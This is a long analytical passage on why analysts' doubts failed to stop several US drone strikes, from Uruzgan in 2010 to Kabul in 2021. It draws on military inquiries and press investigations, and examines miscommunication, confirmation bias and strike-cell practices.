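The sensor operator supplied the new ages without consulting the screeners. When the air controller asked about teenagers and toddlers, the sensor operator answered that they looked about twelve. The screeners agreed only after the pilot had passed this answer on. Holder observes that only the agreed description of the scene changed between 0738 and 0740.

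The air controller then mentioned a weapon, although in the exchanges that Gregory and Holder quote, nobody had reported a child holding one. The commander and the air controller both told McHale that boys in their early teens fought on both sides in Afghanistan. That was a reason not to rely on age alone. But the law allows soldiers to attack a child only if the child is taking a direct part in the fighting, so a boy of twelve standing by a car is still protected.

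The crew's talk of human shields also changed the meaning of the screeners' report, which had described a man helping a child into a vehicle. The drone squadron's commanding officer later argued that a warning about human shields would make everyone more careful about shooting. Perhaps it would, but it also implied to the ground team that the other passengers were fighters, because a human shield is by definition someone fighters hide behind.

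Nobody reported women before the strike, partly because of where the camera was pointed. The sensor operator chose early on to follow the leading pickup, where men sat packed together in the open back. The women and most of the children were in the other two vehicles, and the screeners could see those passengers only when they got out. Some officers who watched the video in Kabul afterwards told a newspaper that there was little ambiguity about the women and "probably children". Gregory doubts this, because the officers already knew whom the strike had hit when they watched it.

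### The message that the vehicles were leaving

After the first reports of children, the commander made an "AirTIC" request to Kandahar for helicopters. Special forces used the term for a precautionary call to bring aircraft closer in case of a fight. A "TIC", for "troops in contact", meant that soldiers were already exchanging fire. As the request moved between headquarters, "AirTIC" became "TIC". The crews of two Army OH-58 Kiowa helicopters took off at about 0630 believing they were going to an emergency. Their commander radioed that he was responding to trucks "with heavy weapons" and 35 to 50 Taliban, although no one had identified a heavy weapon on the vehicles.

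Two F-15E jets then flew over, which the commander had not wanted. The vehicles, which had been heading south towards Khod, turned and drove west along a ridge. At 0708 the air controller told the pilot that their occupants were either trying to outflank his team or "continuing to the west to avoid contact".

According to Geographical Imaginations, the senior screener, who had a digital map, discussed the vehicles' route with a colleague at 0710 and typed that they seemed to be evading the area. The mission intelligence coordinator answered that they might be flanking and that it was too soon to tell. She could see that they had driven past every road that would have taken them round to the American position, so she typed that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". The coordinator replied that the jets had spooked them.

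The pilot did not pass on either message. He told McHale that continuing to treat the vehicles as a possible threat was "the most conservative call", since it kept the troops safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, had always understood a conservative call to mean not firing. At 0719 the pilot reported that the road was "trending to the south". The screener could not correct him because she did not know what he had told the air controller.

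This lost message may have mattered more than the altered one. The commander's grounds for a strike depended on an approaching attack, and even confirming that two children were present would not have shown that the vehicles were going somewhere else. When investigators asked the air controller what the convoy could have done to prevent the strike, he said it could have "travelled north". He had thought of the innocent explanation himself at 0708, but he did not know that an analyst with a map had studied the route and reached the same conclusion.

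### What the command posts knew

Officers in Kandahar could have made the same correction. They had the drone's video on a large screen and could plot the route. But the captain on the night shift had been in the job for three weeks, and the three more senior officers were asleep. He acknowledged the commander's reports and did not wake anyone. His log has an entry at 0536 about dozens of armed people, then nothing for two hours.

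The day shift, which took over at 0735, was more active. Its captain learned of the reported children, saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and went to fetch the unit's lawyer, Capt. Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 0800. Cowan saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video. He also took the screeners' word "child" more seriously because the picture was poor, reasoning that anyone who looked like a child at that resolution must be quite young. The drone crew had reasoned almost the reverse. Cowan recommended a show of force instead of an air strike.

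At 0820 Col. Gus Benton, who commanded the next headquarters up, telephoned from Bagram and asked for Lt. Col. Brian Petit, the officer in charge at Kandahar. Staff had to wake Petit. Benton did not order a strike outright, but Petit understood that he wanted one. Benton told investigators that the vehicles had been getting closer to the American team. When an investigator showed him on a map that the vehicles had been driving away, Benton admitted that he had missed the direction marker on the video.

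Petit nevertheless accepted another unit's offer of Apache helicopters, which would force the vehicles to stop so that troops could search them and question the people inside. This plan might have saved the passengers, but the ground force commander knew nothing about it. According to an officer in Kandahar, the commander's team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach him, staff in Kandahar would have had to type a message to the drone crew. The crew's pilot, who had left out the screener's assessment, would then have radioed the air controller, who would have asked the commander to turn on his satellite phone.

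Meanwhile the commander had grown more afraid of encirclement. At 0744 he heard of new radio traffic calling fighters together. His outposts reported women and children leaving their villages, and by 0806 the air controller was citing "special intelligence" that the northern group was trying to join another force to the south. The commander insisted he told Kandahar between 0820 and 0830 that he was about to approve the attack. McHale's team could not confirm this because the surviving records of the commander's reports before the strike ended at 0650. The day captain said he would have halted the strike if such a report had arrived after the decision to stop and search the vehicles.

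The commander cleared the helicopters to fire at 0843. They attacked three minutes later and destroyed all three vehicles. The survivors did not run or shoot back. Someone watching identified a woman within six minutes and the first children within 25. One of McHale's investigators put the vehicles about 15 km from the team when the helicopters fired, nearly three times as far as when the gunship found them. Holder puts the distance at 21 km. American investigators at first counted 15 or 16 dead. Village elders named 23, and the US Army later made 23 payments to bereaved families.

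### Findings and discipline

According to the summary in U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), McHale found that the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also found that "poorly functioning" command posts failed to give the commander evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not hostile. McHale credited the commander with patience, but found that he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

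He found that the strike was within the rules of engagement but went against the intent of a 2009 order by Gen. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan. McChrystal had told his officers to limit air strikes that were likely to kill civilians. Less than six months before Uruzgan, in Kunduz, American pilots saw a crowd around two hijacked fuel tankers and proposed to scatter the people by flying over them. Their doubt reached the German commander unchanged, but he overruled them, and the bombs killed between 60 and more than 140 civilians.

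After Uruzgan, McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and formally admonished two junior ones. He could not discipline the drone crew through an Army inquiry, so he asked the Air Force to investigate the crew. He also approved new training, including common terminology to use under stress. McHale recommended that the forces stop using "military-aged male" because it had come to imply that a man was hostile, and McChrystal agreed.

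The Air Force's own inquiry, the second into the strike, was led by Brig. Gen. Robert Otto and was less critical of the crew. McHale had criticised "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Evaluating Uruzgan Incident*. Otto accepted that "faulty communications clouded the picture" but found no improper bias towards using force. He thought the pilot was right not to label the movement as flanking or evading, because the pilot's job was to report positions and leave the commander to interpret them. The Air Force published only five of the report's 38 pages, so outsiders cannot examine most of Otto's evidence.

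Otto's defence is weaker because the pilot reported more than positions. The pilot had been calling the movement "tactical" since 0509, which is an interpretation. Even a commander who receives only positions needs to know that an analyst has drawn a conclusion from them.

### The crew, the command posts or the rules

The case against the crew rests on the transcript, in which one of McHale's investigators marked 19 passages that suggested a wish to confirm the vehicles as a good target, and 13 in which the crew modified the screeners' assessments to fit. He told the squadron's commanding officer that "until after the strike" every sign of something other than a target met with "pushback". The commanding officer replied that his crew had grumbled only on its private intercom and that the pilot had kept these opinions off the radio. The radio record does not support that reply. "Possible children"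 and "human shields" both went out over the radio, but the screener's second opinion on the route did not.

His stronger argument was that the air controller had been "leaning extremely far forward" before the crew arrived, and the exchanges between 0454 and 0512 support this. Gregory accepts part of each account. In his reading of the file, the crew joined people who had already decided what the vehicles were, and then strengthened that belief. He also warns against relying on the transcript alone, as most critics have done, because it records the crew's private talk in full but nothing of what officers said to one another in Kandahar and Bagram.

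The command posts' failure should be taken seriously mainly because officers in Kandahar did come to oppose the strike, using the same poor video that the drone crew had. By about 0830 they had a lawyer's opinion against the strike and a plan to stop the vehicles without attacking them. The screeners' reports of children were also available to them. Their failure was to start so late and to have no quick way of telling the commander.

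Holder focuses less on who made the mistake than on how people used the rules. He argues that everyone on the radio treated them as a list of things to find: weapons, men of military age, and movement that could pass for an attack. He calls this the "achievement of compliance", and it does not require anyone to lie. People who have already settled on a strike look for whatever makes it permissible. They treat a report of a child as an obstacle to the strike, and are much less likely to ask whether it means they have misjudged the whole convoy.

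Much in the record fits his account. In his first reply about the vehicles, the air controller spoke of getting "enough to engage". The crew used "positive identification" to mean spotting a weapon, which McHale also criticised as a misuse of the term. Under the rules of engagement, "imminent" did not necessarily mean immediate, which left room for very different judgements. The commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, while the officer leading the helicopters estimated at least a couple of hours. McHale could therefore criticise nearly every stage of the decision and still find that the strike was within the rules.

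Holder overstates his case in places. He writes that the transcript of the incident contains no reference to any part of international humanitarian law, but Gregory quotes the sensor operator telling the pilot that the commander would be assessing "proportionality and distinction", two of its central principles. Not everyone assumed that the passengers were a lawful target, either. Cowan applied the rules and opposed a strike. Yet he also testified that the vehicles met the definition of an imminent threat "at all times", so even his evidence suggests that the rules could support either decision. Holder acknowledges that he cannot generalise from one incident and asks governments to publish similar records of strikes that went as planned.

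These explanations are compatible. Loose rules made it possible to approve the strike, and the drone crew's edits made the case for it look stronger than it was. A working command post might still have stopped the strike.

### Sangin, 6 April 2011

Just over a year later, a Predator killed two Americans, Marine Staff Sgt. Jeremy Smith and Navy corpsman Benjamin Rast, in Sangin, Helmand province. They had become separated from most of their platoon during a firefight and were shooting at insurgents when Marine commanders mistook them for Taliban. The drone's infrared camera showed warm shapes and the flashes of their guns. Smith's father later watched the video and saw only blobs.

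Air Force analysts in Terre Haute, Indiana, were watching the same feed. In October 2011, the Los Angeles Times reported on the military's unpublished investigation and wrote that the analysts had noticed the men were firing west, away from the other Marines, and had typed this into the chat. At one point the analysts called the men friendly, withdrew the description within seconds, and later wrote that they could not tell who they were. The investigators found that neither the drone's pilot in Nevada nor the Marine commanders knew of the analysts' assessment when the pilot fired. They blamed poor communication and mistaken assumptions, and did not find anyone negligent.

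In both cases an analyst formed a doubt and typed it, so the first two of the four steps took place. The Sangin doubt was the weaker one. The analysts' observation about the direction of fire was valuable, but they had not settled what it meant, and a label that appears and vanishes within seconds gives a busy crew little to act on. The doubt then failed at the third step because it stayed in the chat. The screener's assessment that the Uruzgan convoy was leaving also failed at that step, although the coordinator had read it and argued against it.

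The report of children got further. It reached the air controller, who said he would tell the commander, but it failed at the fourth step, after the crew had changed its wording. A rule that somebody must acknowledge every message from the analysts might have helped Smith and Rast. It would have done little in Uruzgan, where the crew acknowledged the messages but disagreed with them. A useful rule there would have required the pilot to read out the screeners' exact words and then say separately that his crew disagreed.

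The Sangin strike also suggests that prejudice cannot fully explain why analysts' doubts failed to stop strikes. Gregory shows that the Uruzgan crew read ordinary Afghan behaviour, such as prayer at dawn, as a sign of the Taliban, and discussed the makes of the vehicles at greater length than the people in them. Nobody in Sangin had that kind of reason to discount a warning about Smith and Rast, who were on the side that everyone watching wanted to protect. The analysts' doubt still did not reach the people who could have held fire.

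## Strike cells in Syria and Somalia, 2014 to 2019: crews that refused and teams that disagreed

In Uruzgan and Sangin, analysts typed their doubts on one base while the people who could hold fire were somewhere else. During its war against Islamic State (ISIS), the United States relied heavily on strike cells, small teams that watch the video feeds, select targets and direct strikes from one room. Sharing a room makes it easier to raise a doubt with the people who can hold fire. But the people who judge the video also proposed the attack, and an outsider who disagrees has to persuade them.

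### How Talon Anvil chose its targets

The best-known cell, Talon Anvil, had about 20 members, most of them from Delta Force, an elite US Army commando unit. They worked around the clock, first in Iraq and later in Syria, in offices with video from as many as a dozen drones on the walls. Dave Philipps, who investigated the cell with two colleagues at The New York Times, said in a Fresh Air radio interview, *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria*, that he thought it had launched 80 or 90 per cent of the strikes in the air war. He had no exact number because the cell's work was secret.

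Many people outside the cell watched the same video. The drone crew might be in Nevada, the analysts in California and the headquarters of the air war in Qatar. The crews did not choose the targets. NextDraft's *The Customer is Not Always Right* quotes a 2022 article by Philipps about the strain on drone pilots, who called the person who chose the targets "the customer".

The normal rules slowed the cell down because it had to watch a target for a certain time, check for civilians and find evidence of enemy activity. A commander, sometimes with a lawyer, then decided whether the rules allowed the strike. Troops may skip this review in self-defence, when an enemy is about to kill them or their allies. According to Philipps, the commander said no or told the cell to wait more often than it liked, so it began to call most of its strikes self-defence.

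By late 2018, Task Force 9, the special operations unit in charge of ground operations in Syria, was claiming self-defence for about 80 per cent of the air strikes it called in, according to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021). Its soldiers were usually well behind the front lines, but the self-defence rule also allowed strikes to protect local allies. Anyone who showed "hostile intent" could be a target, which in some cases could mean a car driving miles from friendly forces.

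A claim of self-defence took lawyers and analysts, the people most likely to ask for another look, out of the decision. It probably also made it harder for anyone still watching to object, because asking to wait appears to put allied soldiers at risk.

### Crews and analysts who objected

Philipps told Fresh Air that pilots had refused to drop weapons because they thought the risk to civilians was unreasonable. Intelligence analysts on the other side of the world argued with the cell over a secure telephone, and others told it to slow down, but Philipps said that "ultimately, it was Talon Anvil that was in charge."

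These are the clearest public reports of doubt acting as a check while a strike was still under discussion, but they contain little detail. They come from a reporter's interviews with unnamed sources, including four officials who had direct contact with the cell. In the radio interview, Philipps gives no date or place for any refusal and does not say what the cell did next. A pilot who refused did not bomb the target himself, but the cell may have sent another aircraft. Other refusals may have gone unreported, because cancelled strikes rarely leave a public record.

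A pilot's power to refuse a strike is most useful when he has had time to study the target. One person Philipps interviewed for his 2022 article said that a fighter pilot might see a target for 20 minutes, while drone crews watched theirs for days, weeks or even months. A fighter pilot can therefore judge that a neighbourhood is too crowded for a bomb, but he is unlikely to notice that the men in a house are not fighters.

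The strike Philipps describes in most detail went ahead. Before dawn one morning in March 2017, a drone circled Karama, a farming village near the Euphrates. Talon Anvil wanted to hit as many targets as possible before allied Syrian forces arrived a week later. It told the crew and analysts it hoped to "go Winchester", meaning to use every bomb and missile on board. It then pointed out a building it believed was an ISIS command centre.

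The team saw nobody moving, and the drone's sensors picked up no enemy radios or mobile phones. The building could have been empty, a quiet command post, or a house full of sleeping families. The team was inclined to watch for a couple of hours, which would probably have shown who was inside as people woke up and came out. Talon Anvil did not want to wait and ordered the crew to drop a 500-pound bomb. Women and children stumbled out of the smoke, and the team counted more than two dozen people dead or seriously injured.

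The team reported the casualties at once. The Times later gave the date and place to US Central Command, which oversaw the war, and Central Command replied, in Philipps's words, that the strike "never happened". Philipps does not say whether anyone formally objected beforehand or considered refusing, so the Karama case shows only that a preference for waiting did not prevent the strike.

The objections did not bring down the overall toll either, though it might have been worse without the pilots who refused. Larry Lewis, an expert on civilian casualties whom the Pentagon had hired, found in 2018 that the rate of civilian casualties had risen every year the cell operated in Syria and was about ten times that of similar operations in Afghanistan. Operators served for only about three months at a time, so each new team had to relearn what the last had learned from its arguments with analysts.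 People who worked with the cell said that bad strikes sometimes came in clusters when a new team arrived.

Defenders of the cell told Philipps that a more cautious campaign might have taken eight years instead of four, leaving more people to suffer under ISIS. This is a serious argument for accepting some risk, but it does little to justify the Karama strike, because the ground attack was a week away and the team wanted only a few hours.

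The generals denied being indifferent. Gen. Stephen Townsend, who commanded the offensive in 2016 and 2017, blamed "the misfortunes of war" for civilian deaths, according to EA WorldView. Gen. Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, called the checks after a strike "an imperfect system" but said his command had always taken the matter seriously.

### Two drones over Baghuz

By March 2019, ISIS held only a crowded camp of about a square mile beside the Syrian town of Baghuz, with the Euphrates behind it. Fighters and tens of thousands of relatives had gathered there, and 29,000 people, mostly women and children, surrendered in six weeks. On the morning of 18 March, an American F-15E dropped a 500-pound bomb and then two 2,000-pound bombs on people sheltering by the river. Task Force 9 had called in the strike, and The New York Times later attributed the order to Talon Anvil.

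Central Command told the Times that ISIS had launched a counterattack before dawn, and that by mid-morning the coalition's drones had fired all their missiles. At about 10 a.m., local Syrian forces said they were in danger of being overrun. The task force had one unarmed drone left in the area, with a standard-definition camera. It followed a group of fighters to where women and children were sheltering. A Special Forces officer looked at the video, saw no civilians and gave the order to attack.

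A second American drone was filming the same ground in high definition. Its video went to the air operations centre at Al Udeid in Qatar, where analysts could see two or three men with rifles and a large group of women and children. According to Philipps, many of those sheltering lay in rows, wrapped in blankets. People lying still under blankets are especially hard to see in a coarse picture, which may explain how the officer missed them. If, for example, the officer's picture was 640 pixels wide and the high-definition picture was 1,920 pixels wide over the same ground, each pixel on the officer's screen would have covered three times the width.

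In their chat log, the analysts noted women, children and a man with a gun but did not mention any active combat, according to details The New York Times obtained. After the first bomb, one analyst typed, "Who dropped that?" Another replied, "We just dropped on 50 women and children."

The task force worked in such secrecy that nobody in Qatar knew a strike was coming. Central Command said the task force did not know the better drone was overhead. The analysts had seen what mattered, but they could not object to a strike they did not know about. They may still have had a chance to help after the first bomb, because about five minutes passed before the jet attacked the survivors, but they first had to find out who was directing the jet.

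Philipps said the counterattack could have been real. He told PBS that there may have been fighting fairly near, though not in the area the camera showed. If so, the task force could have been right that its allies were in danger but wrong about the people by the river.

### How the Pentagon answered

Lt. Col. Dean Korsak, an Air Force lawyer in Qatar, ordered the crews to preserve their video and reported the strike as a possible war crime. He could not get his superiors or Air Force criminal investigators to act, and in August 2019 he complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, who worked on the complaint there, said the office removed the strike from its report and forced him out. A spokesperson disputed this account and said the office had alerted the proper authorities.

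Central Command first acknowledged the strike in November 2021, after the Times sent it the findings. It said the bombs had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 others whose status was unclear, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. Military lawyers told Philipps that anyone the military cannot positively identify as an enemy is a civilian, a rule that would put the civilian toll as high as 64.

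The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then appointed Gen. Michael Garrett to review the case. Garrett and a committee of 20 examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. The U.S. Army's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022) found that the ground force commander had "repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas", and that he had, through no fault of his own, relied on data that was "not fully accurate". Garrett judged him on what he could know at the time and found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war.

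Garrett confirmed that units had missed reporting deadlines and had never taken the steps needed to include the incident in reports to Congress. But he found no attempt to hide anything, judged the complaint to the inspector general unsubstantiated, and wrote that the evidence did not support the Times's allegations of wrongdoing. Middle East Eye reported that no one was disciplined and that the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, said Austin was holding the department itself accountable by ordering changes.

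The review and the newspaper agree that civilians were there and that the commander did not know it, but they disagree about blame and about what happened afterwards. Garrett's published summary does not mention the second drone or the chat, or identify who told the commander that the area was clear or which video they had used. If they had only the standard-definition video, they could honestly report seeing no civilians but could not rule out that some were there. The campaign group CIVIC (2022) urged the Pentagon to publish the full review, which might answer these questions.

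### The pickup at El Buur

On 1 April 2018, Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse, set off to visit Luul's brother in central Somalia. They got a lift in a pickup with several men, some of them members of the militant group al-Shabaab. Near the town of El Buur, an American missile hit the pickup. Luul got out and ran with Mariam, and a second missile killed them both. Her brother Qasim found them about 60 metres from the vehicle.

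The Intercept (2023) published a heavily redacted copy of the U.S. military's inquiry into the strike. The strike cell had recorded everyone who got in and out of the pickup, and its analysts disagreed about whether four or five people were inside. After discussing the count, they reported four adult men. The inquiry found that nobody passed on the disagreement, which had concerned "numbers not sex or age". No one suspected that a woman or child was in the vehicle.

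After the strike, the analysts changed their count to five men. Then a group with decades of combined experience examined the video and found four men, a woman and a child. Three Somali government sources told The Intercept that seven people had been inside.

The disagreement over numbers mattered because analysts who could not agree whether a fifth person got in could not be sure that everyone inside was an adult man. US policy required "near certainty" that the strike would not harm civilians, and a commander who knew about the dispute would have had reason to ask for another look. A later government review of the Trump administration's rules found that in some countries, commanders reportedly applied this standard only to women and children. Where they did, an analyst who mistook a woman for a man also deprived her of the stricter standard's protection.

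The investigating officer called time "the biggest factor", because the experienced reviewers could go back over the recording methodically while the original team felt pressure to report quickly. He found that video quality was not a cause. Some members of the original team had not worked with full-motion video before, and one told him that the team had lost many experienced people because of a contracting problem. Todd Huntley, a former legal adviser to special operations task forces, told The Intercept that inexperienced staff and contractors are under heavy pressure to agree to what they think the commander wants.

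The second missile is harder to explain. The cell thought it was firing at one "survivor running away from vehicle", but Luul was in the open, carrying a child. According to Qasim, she was wearing a loose green garment that covered everything except her face, hands and feet. Sarah Harrison, a Pentagon lawyer at the time, asked why nobody had reassessed before firing again. A former strike cell analyst thought still frames would make the mistake "blatantly obvious", but outsiders cannot check because the military has blacked out the images.

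U.S. Africa Command had announced the day after the strike that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the strike had killed a woman and a child, and blamed the delay on a reporting error. Its commander, Gen. Thomas Waldhauser, said that his forces "adhere to exacting standards" and acknowledge when they fall short. The investigating officer had already concluded that the strike complied with the rules of engagement and that nothing in the procedures had caused the mistaken identification. A separate task force assessment stated that the analysts had done the best they could and had passed their information to the commander appropriately, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the analysts left out their disagreement.

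### Which doubts stopped a strike

In these accounts, only the pilots who refused stopped a bomb from being dropped, and only from their own aircraft. They controlled the weapon, so they did not have to persuade the cell. The risk of killing other people nearby was reason enough to refuse, so they did not have to show that the target was wrong. Analysts who doubted the target itself had to persuade the people who had chosen it, and neither Philipps nor the published inquiries gives an example of an analyst who succeeded.

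In two of the cases, the person who approved the strike received a firm answer that hid weak evidence. The commander at Baghuz heard several times that the area was clear. At El Buur, the analysts settled their argument among themselves and reported one number. A team has to agree on a report before a commander can use it, but it can agree on a range, such as "four or five", as easily as on a single number.

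The task force in Somalia drew a similar lesson. A briefing slide in The Intercept's *Attachment 3-2* (2023) lists a new requirement that staff report any discrepancy up the chain of command, however far the strike has advanced, and permission for everyone in the operations centre to speak up at any point. The Intercept found no sign that the task force had carried out the inquiry's recommendations.

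Even if the task force had followed such a rule at El Buur, Luul and Mariam might still have died. The commander would have learned that the count was in dispute, but he would probably have asked the same analysts to look again. They reviewed the video several times before and after the strike, and each time found no women or children.

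## Kabul 2021: eight hours of video and one mistaken belief

The officer who investigated the El Buur strike thought time had been the biggest factor. In Kabul on 29 August 2021, an American strike cell followed a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours and still mistook its driver for a bomber. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer with Nutrition and Education International (NEI), a Californian aid group. A missile from a Reaper drone killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

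Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport, where US forces were still evacuating people before their final withdrawal. Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, later told a briefing that in the 36 hours before the strike, officers received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Corolla was one of the details that came up most often. McKenzie said some of this intelligence matched what the drones showed over Kabul and some conflicted with it.

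### Following the Corolla

The strike cell, in Qatar, had as many as six Reapers to watch a compound where it believed ISIS-K was planning attacks. At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla stopped there. Two men got out, met a third and took a bag from him. The cell followed the car when it left.

The car picked up another passenger and at 9:35 reached a compound that included NEI's office, though the cell did not know whose office it was. At 11:19 three men took bags and jugs out of the boot. At about the same time, US forces received intelligence that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

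After a stop at another office building, the car returned to NEI at 2 p.m. Men loaded the boot with items that the cell took for explosives, and the car left at 3:47. The driver dropped off his passengers at different places and at 4:51 backed into a walled courtyard about 3 km from the airport, the closest the car had come to it all day. The missile hit the car at 4:53.

Central Command finished its own investigation within two weeks but did not publish it. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 partly redacted pages that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The table compares the military's interpretations with innocent explanations, most of them from Khan and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

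| What the analysts saw | How they interpreted it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at a suspected ISIS-K compound | The car in the intelligence reports | Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, and Ahmadi was at his boss's home |
| A man handing over a computer bag | A link to the airport bombing, which had involved a computer bag | It held his employer's laptop |
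| Men loading a package and a box with great care | Explosives, because of the "careful handling and size" | People also take care with heavy or fragile goods |
| Large containers in the boot | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, where the supply was unreliable |
| Men with bags getting in and out | Part of the plot | Colleagues travelling to and from work |
| An "erratic route" | An attempt to avoid security cameras, as ISIS-K instructed its members to do | A driver with errands to run and passengers to drop off |
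| A man shutting the gate, and someone running in the courtyard | Accomplices at a staging site | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor, and perhaps a relative coming to greet him |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Proof of explosives in the car | Probably a propane tank behind the car |

The analysts also saw the car stop at a Taliban checkpoint. The Taliban were enemies of ISIS-K and were guarding the outer approaches to the airport, so a bomber would have had good reason to avoid them. The stop could have counted against the theory, but the strike cell did not change its mind.

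### How a suspicion became a certainty

Lt. Gen. Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led a second inquiry and concluded that confirmation bias helped cause the strike. He told Stars and Stripes and other reporters that the intelligence could strengthen the belief that this was the right car, "but you can also interpret it as benign".

An observation supports a theory only if it is more likely when the theory is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, expresses this as a multiplication:

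odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times more likely an observation is if the driver is a bomber than if he is innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that a white Corolla at the compound had a 1 per cent chance of belonging to a bomber. The analysts then see five suspicious things (a bag, careful loading, jugs, passengers and an odd route), each twice as likely if the driver is a bomber. The chance rises to 24 per cent, which is a good reason to keep watching but far from enough to justify a strike. If the analysts overrate each sign and treat it as five times as likely, they will reach 97 per cent from the same video.

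The calculation also assumes that analysts judge each observation separately. The jugs looked like explosives mainly because the analysts already suspected the car. If they then treated the "explosives" as a new reason to suspect it, they were counting their original suspicion twice. The cell could grow more confident all day without learning anything that distinguished Ahmadi from a bomber.

The original suspicion had some basis. The next day, militants fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the compound, and Khan reports that journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. The intelligence may therefore have been right about the neighbourhood and the type of car. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said thought the mistake was linking it to a particular house and then to a particular car. US forces never found the Corolla they should have been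 following.

### What reached the cell, and what came too late

Said's team spent 45 days on the inquiry and interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His full report is classified, but a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan*, attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of the law of war.

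One communication problem was that the teams operating the aircraft could give the strike cell context only through a secure chat. As in Uruzgan, anyone with a doubt had to type it and hope that someone busy elsewhere would read it and take it seriously. Said's public statements do not reveal whether anyone on these teams typed a doubt about the car. *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (Associated Press, 2021) cites a defence official as saying that, according to the report, better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike.

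Analysts at the CIA, which had its own drone over the car, did have doubts. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that the agency warned that civilians were probably in the area and that children might be inside the car. The military had already fired, and the missile hit seconds later. The CIA analysts worked in a different place from the strike cell, and Just Security blames a breakdown in communication for the delay. Even instant communication might not have helped if the analysts saw the children only after the launch.

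The strike cell reported two adult men at the scene, one in the car and one outside it. Said's team reviewed the military's video and saw a child in the compound about two minutes before the launch. Said said the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer had to be looking for one. He told CBS News (*Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*) and other outlets that the operators "100% did not pick up on the child". According to Just Security, he later told The New York Times that the video showed two children and four adults with nine seconds to go.

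Outsiders can check part of this because Central Command released about 25 minutes of video from two Reapers in January 2022, after another lawsuit by the newspaper. The images are sometimes hard to make out, according to The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians*, and the colour recording shows only slightly more detail than the other. Some victims were also very small; the Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) lists a girl of three and another child of two among the dead. Said was probably right that the children were easy to miss, but that was a reason to look for longer before reporting two adult men.

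### Live video and the review afterwards

Six of the nine witnesses in Central Command's investigation recalled learning immediately after the missile hit that civilians were in the area and might be dead. Within 20 minutes, several officials and members of the strike team knew that military analysts had seen possible civilian casualties on the video. Two to three hours after the strike, analysts who had reviewed the footage frame by frame concluded that it had killed three children. An officer reported this to the two top American commanders in Afghanistan.

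Two minutes of video at 30 frames a second contains 3,600 frames, and someone watching live sees each of them once. Reviewers can stop on a blurred shape, go back to see where it came from and compare it with a person of known height. Before the strike, the cell was watching for signs of an attack, while the analysts who reviewed the video afterwards were looking for people the missile might have hit.

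Said told reporters, "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks; they didn't" (Vergun, *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*). At a single briefing, McKenzie said both that "this was not a rushed strike", because the cell had followed the car for eight hours, and that his forces had been under "extreme time pressure" and could not study the target's habits over a longer period.

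The cell had eight hours to consider whether the car was a threat, but by McKenzie's timings it had only about two minutes to see who was in the courtyard. Watching the car for hours could not show who lived there. McKenzie said the cell fired when it did because the car was stationary, which he thought reduced the danger to civilians. The cell also set the missile to explode inside the vehicle. The team expected the courtyard walls to shield pedestrians in the street, but none of these precautions protected people inside the courtyard.

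The cell could probably have waited. One witness told investigators that, around the time the car parked, new intelligence indicated the airport attack would not come until the following day. Officers still feared losing the target, and McKenzie said the car could have reached the airport boundary "in a matter of moments", a serious risk if it held a bomb. But the car had just parked behind a closed gate, with drones overhead, and the cell could have fired as soon as the car moved. More people were also coming into view. The reviewers found one child two minutes before launch and two children with four adults nine seconds before, so even another minute of watching might have changed the cell's count.

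More time with the video would not necessarily have cleared Ahmadi himself. The analysts who found the dead children had established who was in the courtyard, but senior officers still believed the car had been a legitimate target. On 1 September, Gen. Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". He told reporters that the military had applied "the same level of rigor that we've done for years", according to Good Morning America.

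Journalists corrected the mistake by interviewing Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and finding security camera footage of him from that day. The New York Times published its findings on 10 September, and McKenzie admitted a week later that the strike had been a mistake. Analysts can come to doubt a count of people in a courtyard by watching the video again, but they usually need another source to doubt a belief about what is in a closed car boot.

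### Whether the mistake was reasonable

Said called the strike "an honest mistake" and the operators' conclusion "not unreasonable" given the information they had. When he asked people why they had made a decision, they all gave a logical answer. He did not think any one person had caused the error. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Accountability for Erroneous Kabul Strike Up to Combatant Commands*, he blamed "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people.

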